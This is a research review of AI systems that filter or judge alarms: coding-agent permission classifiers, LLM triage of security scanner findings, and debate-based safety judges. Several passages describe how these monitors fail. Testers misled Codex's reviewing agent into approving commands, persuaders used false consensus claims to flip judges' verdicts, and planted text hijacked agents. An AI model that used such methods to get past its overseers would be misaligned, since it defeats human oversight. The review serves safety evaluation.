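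Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for them. But according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, so it also covers people who might have read each prompt carefully. These results used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic may have improved the classifier since publishing them.

OpenAI has a similar filter for its coding assistant, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and must ask permission to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that now answers these requests in place of the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed permission, and the reviewing agent approved 713. Of the seven it refused, Codex found a safer way to do four and stopped to ask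 the user about three.

This filter caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks, of several kinds, that used planted text to try to hijack the assistant. Like the other company's filter, it was weakest on overeager actions, although the two test sets differ too much for a direct comparison. The reviewing agent also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, but this figure assumes the users were right. If tired users had approved some dangerous requests, a filter that approved them too would score well. Trębacz and colleagues add that their testers misled the reviewing agent into approving commands, and that it never reviews harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox.

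### Security scanners

Software companies use scanners that read source code without running it and flag patterns that often indicate a vulnerability. These scanners produce so many false alarms that some developers silence them altogether. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested whether AI agents could sort the alarms first. They ran four scanners on a public benchmark of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 of them vulnerable. The other 1,325 were harmless, but 1,303 of those set off at least one scanner.

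One of these programs stores a user's input under one label and a fixed, safe value under another, then runs a command built from the safe value. The scanners detect that user input enters the store and that something from the store ends up in a command, but they cannot track which label the program reads. An agent that reads the code can, so it can check the innocent explanation that the command is built from the safe value.

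The best combination was an agent framework called SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, which left only 6.3% of the harmless programs flagged. Xiong and Zhang then gave the same agent the vulnerable programs. It finished 1,411 of them and wrongly dismissed 314 (22%) as false alarms.

The agent's miss rate varied widely by type of vulnerability. It dismissed about 1% of SQL injection flaws, in which text typed by an attacker runs as a database command, and 2% of similar flaws involving system commands. It dismissed 77% of weak encryption cases and 85% of weak hashing cases (hashing scrambles data such as passwords). The published rates imply that these two types, together with insecure cookies and the mixing of trusted with untrusted data, account for 289 of the 314 misses but only about a quarter of the vulnerabilities.

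With an injection flaw, the agent can trace the attacker's text through the program to the point where it does damage. A weak hash function gives the agent no such path to trace. The program works as written, and the agent has to know that attackers can break the algorithm. Xiong and Zhang report that the agent sometimes dismissed these alarms as matters of good practice, or assumed protections that did not exist. A company whose software had mostly injection flaws would lose very few real alarms by installing this filter, but a company that relied on the scanners to find outdated cryptography would lose most of the alarms it needed.

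On this benchmark, the agent cleared fewer than four false alarms for every real vulnerability it wrongly dismissed. But about half of the benchmark's programs are vulnerable, far more than is normal. If only 1% were vulnerable and the error rates stayed the same, the agent would clear about 400 false alarms for every real vulnerability it dismissed.

Xiong and Zhang also randomly sampled 50 alarms from real Java projects, 31 of which were false. OpenHands, an agent framework, gave very different results depending on which model it used. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and don't include two of GPT-5's runs.

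| Model | False alarms cleared | Real vulnerabilities dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

All three models received the same instruction, to verify whether each alarm was real or false. The model that cleared 93% of the false alarms, a figure reported in the study's abstract, also dismissed two thirds of the real ones. The sample is small and one researcher labelled nearly all of the alarms, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. A company could move from one end of this table to the other by changing only the model in its filter.

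The most encouraging test used 50 alarms from recent C and C++ projects, whose flaws became public after the model's training had ended. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 cleared 21 of the 22 false alarms and only 1 of the 28 real ones. Without the agent framework, the same model cleared 8 false alarms, and still only 8 when the researchers gave it every file the agent had opened. The improvement therefore seems to come from investigating step by step, following a variable from one file to the next, rather than from having more text to read. Xiong and Zhang still advise against letting such agents suppress alarms automatically.

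### The evidence a filter can see

Other scanners attack a running website and study its responses. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review alarms from one such scanner, Burp Suite. The scanner had raised 91 alarms on two practice websites, and 70 were correct. For each alarm, their system sent the suspicious request again and gave the response to the model. With the best prompt, the model dismissed 10 of the 21 false alarms but also 16 of the 70 true ones, so most of its dismissals were wrong.

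All ten false alarms that the filter cleared concerned SQL injection, as did most of the true alarms it wrongly dismissed. It dismissed 10 of the 12 false SQL injection alarms and 13 of the 18 true ones, so it was doing little more than dismissing SQL injection alarms in general. A database error message can appear on the page after a real attack or after harmless text containing a fragment of database code, and the two responses look alike.

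SQL injection was among the types that Xiong and Zhang's agent handled best. That agent could read the source code, while the model behind Burp Suite had only the website's response. A filter's blind spots therefore depend on the evidence it receives as well as the type of danger, and good results for one type of alarm may not carry over to a pipeline that gives the model different evidence.

Sun and colleagues also identify a problem with how scanners group alarms. Burp Suite had grouped its 91 detections into about 30 alerts, and all 21 false alarms were in about five groups that also contained true ones. A model that gives one verdict per group must keep or dismiss the true and false alarms in these groups together. At its best, this approach cleared 9 false alarms and lost 25 true ones. Judging each case separately cleared more false alarms and lost fewer true ones. The exact figures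 are uncertain (the 95% interval for the share of false alarms cleared is 19% to 76%), but the problem would arise in any pipeline that gives a mixed group a single verdict.

The researchers repeated the test with another scanner, ZAP, to see whether the results held. The model cleared 8 of 27 false alarms but also wrongly cleared 7 of 55 true ones. All seven were command injections, a type it had never wrongly cleared in the test with Burp Suite. In each case the repeated request had produced no visible output, and the model took this as a sign that no attack had worked.

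Tsegai and colleagues found the same mistake on a larger scale when AI agents triaged security alarms. They replayed four days of recorded activity on a company network, including a multi-stage attack, and gave the agents 1,247 of the resulting alarms, 225 of them related to the attack. Each agent could search the network's records before dismissing an alarm or passing it to an analyst. The researchers compared five ways of organising a single agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best dismissed 40% of the attack alarms and the worst 70%. Because most alarms were harmless, about 92% of the best agent's dismissals were still correct.

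One agent, which used each search result to choose its next search, dismissed 30% of attack alarms when at least one search found something and 99% when none did. An empty result shows only that one particular search found nothing, perhaps because the agent looked at the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Empty results hardly changed the dismissal rate for harmless alarms. The habit of dismissing alarms after empty searches is hard to notice because most of these dismissals were correct, with 937 correct and 211 wrong across the five designs.

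The agents also put no more work into dismissals than into escalations, although nobody checks dismissals. Four of the five agents retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alarm than before escalating one.

Agents made more wrong decisions after reviewing their own answers. In one design, the agent wrote questions to check its answer and then revised its decision. It corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 right ones to wrong, and the number of attack alarms it escalated fell from 121 to 67. In a second design, the agent critiqued its own answer, which corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, mostly by escalating harmless alarms. In about three quarters of the second design's reversals, the agent had found no new records and had only reinterpreted the old ones.

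However, the five designs made different mistakes. A rule that dismissed an alarm only when all five agreed to dismiss it would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alarms, compared with 134 for the best single design, and would have sent 143 harmless alarms to analysts. Varying how the agents investigate thus reduced the overlap between their errors, even though they all ran on the same model. Tsegai and colleagues' own system, which adds a challenger and a judge, did better still and belongs with the debate designs.

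These miss rates may overstate the practical danger. Nearly all the attack alarms came from two scanning phases, in which the attacker probes a website with many similar requests. An analyst who received half of these alarms would probably still notice the attack. GPT-4.1 is also well over a year old, and newer models may search better.

### A comparison with and without the filter

Most of these studies give a filter a fixed list of alarms. Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, instead ran a whole system with and without a filter. The system is an AI agent that attacks deliberately vulnerable websites and reports the weaknesses it finds. To filter these reports, a second model checks each finding against the recorded evidence, and ordinary code enforces its verdict. Moutesidis pre-registered the main studies, fixing the hypotheses, statistical tests and pass marks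 before the first run.

In a set of 20 runs, the 10 with the filter removed a median of two findings each, and the 10 without it removed none. The median precision of the reports was 47% with the filter and 35% without it. Another 40 runs separated the effect of the model's verdicts from that of the system's fixed rules for accepting them. The verdicts removed 29 findings, and the rules alone removed none.

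With both parts switched on, the system kept 76 of 81 true findings, or 94%. Moutesidis had required 95% confidence that the system keeps at least 90%, and the system failed because the lower confidence limit was 87.5%. In one of the five lost findings, the agent had taken over another user's account, but a separate component had blacked out the text that the checking model needed to quote as proof.

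The filter also caught only 23% of the false findings. It removed 19 findings, 14 false and 5 true, so about a quarter of its removals were mistakes. Its 94% retention rate looks less impressive given that it left nearly all findings in place.

But the checking model also corrected some of other components' mistakes. Simple automatic checks, which ran in every version of the system, had wrongly marked some real findings as false, and the model restored three of them. Partly because of the checks' errors, the 94% should be compared with the 96% of true findings kept in runs with neither the model nor the rules, rather than with 100%.

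The study's main weakness is that a model from the same family as the agent decided which findings were true, and the planned human check has not yet happened. The design is still the right one for the question. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026), which studies AI critics in the automated search for good machine-learning models, found that adding a critic can make results worse. It recommends comparing every system that has a critic with a version that has none.

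| Test | False alarms cleared | True alarms kept |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, overeager actions | 95% | 89% |
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | 95% | 96% |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java benchmark | 94% | 78% |
| Xiong and Zhang, recent C and C++ code | 95% | 96% |
| Sun and colleagues, Burp Suite | 48% | 77% |
| Sun and colleagues, ZAP | 30% | 87% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, best single agent | Over 99% | 60% |
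| Moutesidis, model and rules | 23% | 94% |

The tests use different alarms and different models, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems. They show, however, that a filter that clears more false alarms doesn't necessarily dismiss more true ones. The agent that followed variables through recent C and C++ code did well at both tasks, while the model that had only a website's responses did badly at both. Adjusting how readily a given filter dismisses alarms reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas giving it better evidence can reduce both.

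### What a high rejection rate leaves out

Some developers describe their filters by the share of alarms they reject. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) presents a system in which some AI agents search widely used software for vulnerabilities and others try to refute their findings. The system is meant to reduce false reports, which are a serious problem. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

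In the first round, one agent argues that a suspected bug is real, and two others are told to refute it. The suspected bug advances only if neither opponent can refute it based on the code. The second round has three opponents, and later rounds add a practical test and a critic that uses a model from another company. This comes close to the combination that looked riskiest at the outset, a role that must argue for dismissal and can also remove the alarm. Although one agent defends the alarm, a single good refutation is enough to remove it. Suppose each of the five opponents in the first two rounds independently had a 10% chance of producing a convincing but wrong refutation of a real bug. Only 59% of real bugs would then reach the third round.

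Over 31 days, the system rejected about 135 of roughly 171 suspected bugs, or 79%. In two projects where Agarwal applied the final version of the procedure, it rejected 25 of 30, or 83%. These rates don't measure what share of the real bugs the system kept. A system that rejected four in five suspected bugs at random would score about the same. Even if all 36 survivors were real, the system could have kept every real bug, or it could have rejected half of them if the original 171 contained 72.

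The results outside the system are better evidence, but only about the alarms that passed the filter. They include four entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and several fixes that maintainers accepted, which suggests that these alarms are often correct. Agarwal states that the evaluation does not measure the system's sensitivity.

In one known case, the reviewers wrongly rejected a real bug. An agent had found a calculation that could overflow in lcms2, a library that handles colours in images. The reviewers unanimously voted to drop the finding because they believed the smallest file that would trigger the fault was 174 megabytes, and they saw no plausible way for an attacker to deliver it. Their reasoning was sound for a file that large, but none of them had looked for a smaller one. Another agent, assigned to search for other ways to trigger the fault, then found a 4.8-kilobyte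 file that worked. Agarwal overrode the rejection, and the bug received an entry in the public catalogue.

The agents were no more reliable when they agreed that a bug was real. More than 80 of them, including ten dedicated reviewers, endorsed a serious vulnerability that did not exist in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. They all shared a false assumption about how the software handles altered messages. A fresh agent disproved the claim by compiling the program and running three test cases. Agarwal then required a practical test before any report, but the lcms2 case shows that this requirement does not stop reviewers from rejecting a real bug before anyone has looked for a workable way to trigger it.

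The lcms2 finding survived because its rejection could be reversed and a person was there to reverse it. Agarwal suggests automating that step with an agent that argues for any finding the others unanimously rejected, but has not yet tested the idea. Such an agent could work wherever rejected alarms are kept, for example in a scanner's log or a security team's records. It would help little in Claude Code, where a command runs as soon as the second stage clears it.

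## Tests of AI judges that hear a case for dismissal

A filter dismisses an alarm by itself, but in designs modelled on a courtroom, a bad argument for dismissal causes harm only if the judge accepts it. Of the three safety systems described below, only Aetheria has published error rates both with and without the defender.

### One exchange in Aetheria

He and colleagues illustrate their content-safety system with a case that combines a picture and a text about chemicals that are dangerous together. A Preprocessor first turns the picture into a written description, so every later agent works from text. A Supporter then looks up similar past cases and lists their warning signs and any differences from the new case.

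The Strict Debater interprets the material in the worst light and gives it a risk score between 0 and 1. The Loose Debater replies with a harmless interpretation and its own score. In the second round, each debater responds to the other's argument. In the chemicals case, the Loose Debater conceded in this round because the evidence of physical danger outweighed the apparently innocent intent.

Under its rules, the Arbiter looks first for a benign context, then for a concrete violation, and defaults to "safe" if it finds neither. The concession removed the grounds for finding a benign context, so the Arbiter could go on to look for a violation, such as instructions someone could follow to do harm. The order matters more when both debaters have a point. Suppose a user mentions a chemistry class but also asks for workable quantities. If the Arbiter decides that the educational setting outweighs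 the risk, it stops without separately checking whether the quantities amount to a violation. The default also helps the Loose Debater, which can win by creating enough doubt. He and colleagues chose this default to avoid suppressing too much harmless content.

### Removing the defender

He and colleagues tested Aetheria on 3,274 difficult items, of which between 43% and 50% were risky, depending on the type of content. They then removed the debaters, first one at a time and then both. The published precision and recall imply these approximate error rates:

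| Content | Error | Full system | Without the Loose Debater | Arbiter alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Dangers missed | 9% | 8% | 22% |
| Text | Harmless items flagged | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Images | Dangers missed | 15% | 35% | 4% |
| Images | Harmless items flagged | 9% | 4% | 61% |
| Text with images | Dangers missed | 15% | 10% | 12% |
| Text with images | Harmless items flagged | 13% | 20% | 51% |

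On text with images, adding the Loose Debater reduced alarms, as one would expect of a dismissal role. It prevented about 53 false alarms and lost about 28 real ones, a ratio of roughly two to one. If only 1% of the items had been dangerous and the error rates had stayed the same, the ratio would have been about 140 to one.

On images alone, adding the Loose Debater made the system catch far more dangers and raise more false alarms. He et al. suggest that the system focused too narrowly on rigid rules without the Loose Debater, but this does not explain why it would miss more dangers. Perhaps the Strict Debater argues better when an opponent forces it to show that a risk is real.

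The same two-round system caught 85% of the dangers in text with images in the main test and 87% in a separate run, so differences of two or three points may be noise. The five-point loss on text with images is some evidence of a real effect, and the twenty-point gain on images is probably real.

The choice of model also mattered. Aetheria normally uses a small model, GPT-4o-mini, for the debaters and a larger one, GPT-4o, for the Arbiter. When GPT-4o filled every role, the system missed 38% of the dangerous images instead of 15%. He and colleagues found that GPT-4o made a poor Strict Debater because it interpreted subtle hazards too charitably. This kind of design can therefore miss real hazards when the debater arguing for an alarm is weak, as well as when the one arguing for dismissal is persuasive.

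### Two more courtrooms

Lin and colleagues tested their critic, defender and judge on chatbots' answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Before the debate, their system picks the five safety issues most relevant to the case, which both sides must argue about. The debate ends early if the critic and the defender agree on the level of risk. The judge then gives a score from one to ten.

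Cohen's kappa measured how well the verdicts agreed with human labels on 11,100 answers. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, kappa was 0.57 without debate, 0.70 after one round, 0.73 after three and 0.72 after five. GPT-4o judging alone reached 0.76 at about twice the cost.

Debate clearly helped this small judge, but the defender may not have caused the improvement. Lin and colleagues did not run a test that removed only the defender, so the gain could have come from the critic or the extra computation. They also report no false-positive or false-negative rates, and a judge with a kappa of 0.73 could be missing many unsafe answers or flagging many safe ones.

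*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system whose agents argue from a written safety policy. For each case, the system retrieves the three most relevant passages of the policy, and an attacker and a defender then debate for two rounds. The judge rates the breach of policy and the practical danger, each from 1 to 3. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

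The defender's instructions suggest arguing that doing harm would still take rare skills or equipment, that the information is available elsewhere, or that an exemption such as research applies. The instructions also ask for figures, such as the claim that an answer supplies only 20% of the knowledge needed. The attacker has to produce similar estimates, such as the hours of research an answer would save. Neither side can measure these quantities, so the judge may end up weighing invented numbers.

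Suleymanov and colleagues tested the system on answers to nine kinds of attack, which three people had labelled by hand:

| System | Accuracy | Unsafe answers missed | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard with GPT-OSS-20B | 91% | 4% | 12% |
| CourtGuard with Llama-3-70B | 92% | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, no debate | 92% | 10% | 7% |

The two versions of CourtGuard use the same roles and rules, but one misses nearly three times as many unsafe answers. The third system, a single model that OpenAI trained to apply a written policy, was as accurate as either version of CourtGuard. Suleymanov and colleagues tested different policies and numbers of rounds, but their main ablation never removes only the defender, so their results cannot show how many correct alarms the defender prevents.

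### When debate helps a judge

Many of these designs draw on AI safety via debate, a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human picks the winner. The proposal assumes that true claims are easier to defend than false ones when an opponent is looking for flaws. If so, a judge could supervise systems that have more knowledge than the judge does.

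In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) summarise two experiments from 2024 that support using debate. Khan and colleagues found that language models tended to be more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and Kenton and colleagues found settings in which debate helped a weak model to judge stronger ones. The benefit seems clearest when the judge lacks expertise or information that the debaters have.

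Chen and colleagues tested a task closer to reviewing alarms, in which a judge has to decide whether an AI-written answer contains a mistake. In the competitive version, one model had to argue that it did and another that it did not. GPT-4o-mini argued one side against Llama-3.1-70B and also served as the judge. The published scores imply these results:

| Task | Mistakes caught alone | Mistakes caught after debate | Precision alone | Precision after debate |
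|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing maths problems | 98% | 64% | 66% | 67% |
| Checking facts | 88% | 62% | 66% | 70% |
| Deciding whether a question is answerable | 78% | 37% | 64% | 73% |

Debate made the judge miss between a quarter and a half of the mistakes it had caught alone, and precision rose only slightly. Chen and colleagues found that the debaters often misrepresented what the task required and made overconfident claims. The loss was smaller when Llama was the judge. They measured this with F2, a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to sensitivity. Over ten runs, the average F2 score fell from 77 to 71 for Llama and from 81 to 62 for GPT-4o-mini.

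They explain the failure with a model in which debaters can say anything without penalty and care only about winning. In the worst case, even an ideal judge learns nothing about the truth from their messages, and a real judge can do worse by believing them. The economic case for opposed advocates avoids this problem by assuming that advocates cannot make up evidence.

Telling the agents to agree does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues found that when debaters sought consensus, a strong model would abandon a correct judgement to agree with a weaker partner. *Adversarial Review* describes a related failure in code review, where one agent reviews a program and a critic checks the review. In the basic version, the agents sometimes agreed without enough evidence. Adding constraints to their prompts gave the best F1 score of the methods tested on a code review benchmark. In a safety pipeline,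 an agent could likewise drop a valid objection before the judge sees any dispute.

Chen and colleagues got better results from a collaborative version. Debaters had to support their claims with quotations, which the system checked word for word. They also had to look for weaknesses in their own claims and admit when the other side was right. Together, GPT-4o-mini and Llama averaged an F2 score of 83.5 over ten runs, compared with 81.0 for the better model alone. The gain is modest, but this defender did not make the judge miss a large share of the mistakes it would otherwise have caught.

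### Judges under pressure

A defender that keeps arguing also tests how easily the judge changes its verdict. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta asked nine AI models for verdicts and then challenged each verdict for up to ten turns. The 14 judging tasks covered safety, toxicity, political answers and detecting AI-written text, each with both yes/no verdicts and five-point ratings.

The scripted challenges ranged from mild doubt to a false claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed, with a counterargument and an appeal to expert authority in between. Another condition mixed these tactics. In the hardest condition, a second model tried to persuade the judge and adapted its arguments to the judge's replies.

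Repeating the question or making a trivial change to the prompt altered only 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The false claim of consensus was the most effective tactic in a single turn, changing about 27% of verdicts. The adaptive persuader changed fewer verdicts at first but had changed about half by the tenth turn.

Five of the six datasets had correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the changed verdicts were improvements. Of the changed verdicts, 56–63% moved away from the correct label under scripted challenge and 70% did under the adaptive persuader.

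A judge that is mostly right can lose accuracy even if it gives up wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones, so these figures do not mean that the judges held on to their wrong verdicts more firmly. Suppose a judge is right about 70 of 100 items, and a challenge changes 30 of its verdicts, 18 for the worse and 12 for the better. The judge abandons 26% of its correct verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones, so the challenge contained some useful information. Its accuracy still falls from 70% to 64%, because it had more correct verdicts to lose. If a persuader changes 50 verdicts, 35 for the worse and 15 for the better, the judge abandons half of each kind, and its accuracy drops to 50%.

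Averaged over all tasks and types of pressure, Grok-4.1 with reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts, while GPT-5 kept 42%. The three judges that kept the most verdicts were the only three run with step-by-step reasoning. Differences between model families may explain this, but Grok-4.1 kept only 65% without reasoning. A developer could easily test the effect of reasoning before choosing a judge.

Initial disagreement was another warning sign, because the nine models were most likely to change their verdicts on items they had disagreed about before any pressure. A pipeline could send such items to a person instead of letting a defender argue about them.

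The experiment has several limits as evidence about dismissal roles. The researchers chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, although the adaptive persuader was about as effective as it was on the borderline items. The researchers did not test people with the same challenges, so the study doesn't show whether human judges would change their verdicts less often. Nobody argued for the judge's original verdict, as a critic would in a debate. The challenger always opposed the judge's first answer, so only the challenges to "unsafe" verdicts resemble a case for dismissal.

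### False reassurance and false alarms

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested more directly whether a model accepts reassurance too easily. They asked AI models to audit functions, short units of code, for security flaws, and gave them an automatic analyser's notes about risky operations in each function. Some notes gave assurances, such as that the program checks a value before using it, while others raised concerns, such as a missing check.

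Each function came in two versions, one with a real flaw and one that a programmer had fixed. For some flawed functions, Liu and Gao replaced the true concerns with false assurances that the missing check existed. For some fixed functions, they added false claims that a check was missing. They compared each false note with true notes about the same operations in the same function, so any difference in the verdicts came from whether the notes were true, not from the code or the operations mentioned.

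One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. False alarms were apparently meant to mislead it, but it correctly cleared 79% of the fixed functions with them, compared with 67% with true notes. Its answers suggest that this was because it usually looked for a check it was told was missing, and found it, but often repeated the claim that a check was present without examining it. It disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false assurances.

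Some models call nearly everything vulnerable, so a false alarm has little room to move them. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note pulled verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The researchers fixed their hypothesis and analysis before testing seven more models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 percentage points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The average asymmetry was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). In four of the seven models, false assurances significantly reduced the share of flaws found, by 13 to 19 points.

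This matters for dismissal roles because a defence often relies on assurances, for example that the user gave permission or that another part of the program checks the input. A judge that accepts such claims without verifying them gives the defender an advantage. The effect could be smaller in a debate, where the judge knows that the defender is arguing for one side and a critic can object.

Liu and Gao then asked deepseek-chat to check each note against the code as a separate task. It rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could find most of the errors when asked to check for them. But it also rejected 45% of the true concerns, compared with only 2% of the true assurances. A filter that deleted every concern this model rejected would keep only 55% of the correct ones. The difference between 2% and 45% shows a strong bias against alarms, although the test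 covered only one model and a true concern about one operation does not always mean that the whole function is vulnerable.

The remedy that worked best used the same kind of check without deleting anything. A separate call to the model checked each note against the code, and the auditor then saw the confirmed notes and a list of the contradicted ones. On 300 new pairs, this helped deepseek-chat find 66% of flawed functions under false assurances, up from 54%. Its accuracy with true notes did not change. A second model, qwen-plus, improved by 6 points, but the gain was not statistically significant.

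In an earlier comparison, withholding the rejected notes helped only about half as much as showing them. An auditor that sees a rejected concern can disagree with the rejection, which may be why the checker's bias against true concerns did no measurable harm in the final test.

Simpler remedies were unreliable. Presenting assurances as claims to verify seemed to add 18 points on the first 83 functions, but on new functions the gain shrank to about 8 points and was no longer statistically significant. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note did not help, even when the line plainly contradicted the note.

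### Rhetoric and human judges

Human judges can be swayed too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people written debates about detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic, such as padding its argument, adding jargon, relying on a logical fallacy or stressing a favourable first impression.

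The tactics moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They worked for both true and false accusations, so they weakened the link between winning and being right. The study was too small to show which tactics worked. The researchers also kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so the result shows that such debates can mislead people, but not how often ordinary debates would.

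Speaking order had a larger effect. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the same were true of alarms, presenting the alarm before the defence would protect correct alarms but also make false ones harder to dismiss. A developer could measure this by swapping the order on the same cases.

Focusing on physical evidence may be a safeguard. Among the participants who explained their decisions, those who focused on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues did not instruct anyone to do this, so careful readers may have been more likely to do it. Still, the result fits the benefit that Chen and colleagues saw from requiring quotations and that Liu and Gao saw from checking claims separately.

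### Why the errors run in different directions

The findings seem to conflict on which way judges' verdicts shift. In *Jagged Judges*, yes/no verdicts that changed under pressure tended to move towards "unsafe" or its equivalent, while five-point ratings tended to move towards "safe". Liu and Gao found that false assurances pulled verdicts towards "safe" and that false alarms often backfired. In Chen and colleagues' competitive debates, the judge reported far fewer mistakes. No experiment has varied all the relevant conditions together, but the differences in design suggest some explanations.

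Meta's researchers counted changes from a judge's first answer. A judge that first says "safe" can change only to "unsafe", so a judge that first calls most items safe will probably make most of its changes towards "unsafe". This could happen even if it gave up "unsafe" verdicts more easily than "safe" ones. Predicting the effect of a dismissal role requires knowing how often a judge abandons a correct "unsafe" verdict when someone argues for "safe". The published shares of changed verdicts do not show this.

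Whether the judge can check a claim probably matters as well. In Liu and Gao's audits, a model could refute a false alarm by finding the relevant safeguard in the code. A judge deciding whether a remark is toxic has nothing comparable to look up, so when someone insists that the remark is harmful, it can only reconsider and may settle on the more cautious answer. A defender might therefore do the most damage when its assurance sounds specific enough to believe but is of a kind the judge doesn't usually check.

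The answer format could explain the split within Meta's results. A yes/no judge can change its answer only by reversing it, and most reversals came on the first turn. A judge using a five-point scale can shift one point at a time, which Meta's researchers suggest makes gradual movement towards "safe" easier. They counted a rating as changed only if it moved at least two points, or from the midpoint to an extreme. Under the adaptive persuader, 10% of ratings had changed after one turn and 45% after ten. The debates in Aetheria and CourtGuard last two rounds, which leaves less time for this drift. An appeals process that let a user argue with an AI judge indefinitely would be much more vulnerable to it.

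## Experiments with people on false alarms and assigned dissent

Clearing false alarms improves a reviewer's attention only if false alarms make people miss real ones. Psychologists have tested whether they do with students watching gauges and searching pictures, and Anthropic has tested a version of this with paid programmers. Researchers have separately studied whether a group decides better when someone has to argue the other side.

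### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

People may hesitate to act when an unreliable alarm sounds, and they may stop trusting it when it is silent. Researchers call acting on an alarm *compliance* and trusting its silence *reliance*. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because an alarm that sounds too often can still be trusted when it is quiet. Missed dangers should reduce only reliance.

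Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this theory on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. This failure occurred in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

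| | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct alarm | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with a false alarm | | 35% | |
| Agreed with a correct silence | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with a mistaken silence | | | 5% |
| Time to respond to a correct alarm | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

The students who got many false alarms still caught 93% of the failures. They took about four times as long to respond, probably because they checked the gauge first, and they accepted a third of the false alarms as real.

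False alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory did not predict. The third group's alarm never missed a failure, so those students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even before any alarm, their average tracking error was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect alarm or no alarm, apparently because they were watching the gauge anyway. The group whose alarm missed many failures averaged 182, though with about eight students in each group this difference could be chance.

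The fourth group's alarm was silent for most failures, but the published rates imply that its students still caught about 96% of them. They did this by reading the gauge themselves. A reviewer has nothing equivalent to read after a binding dismissal, so the results do not necessarily favor a filter that removes false alarms but causes some misses.

### Rare targets

The gauge failed in half of the trials, but most pipelines look for much rarer problems. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* describes an experiment, published by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005, in which people searched images somewhat like those on an airport baggage scanner. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This matters for dismissal roles because clearing false alarms raises the share of real dangers in what the reviewer reads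 next.

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these misses were slips of the finger. Someone who has answered "nothing there" a hundred times in a row may press the same key again just as they notice the target. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothing, birds and food. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of images with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
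|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When people could make corrections, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect, but the group had only ten people, so the difference between 4% and 10% could still be real. Nearly all the corrections (94%) reversed misses. An undo button might therefore help hurried reviewers catch many of the dangers they first dismiss, provided that the dismissal does not take effect immediately.

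Slips probably don't explain all the misses. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, which makes slips less likely, but Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found that expert mammographers also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people on targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most of the misses to drifting attention, and an undo button can't help people correct a miss if they never noticed the target.

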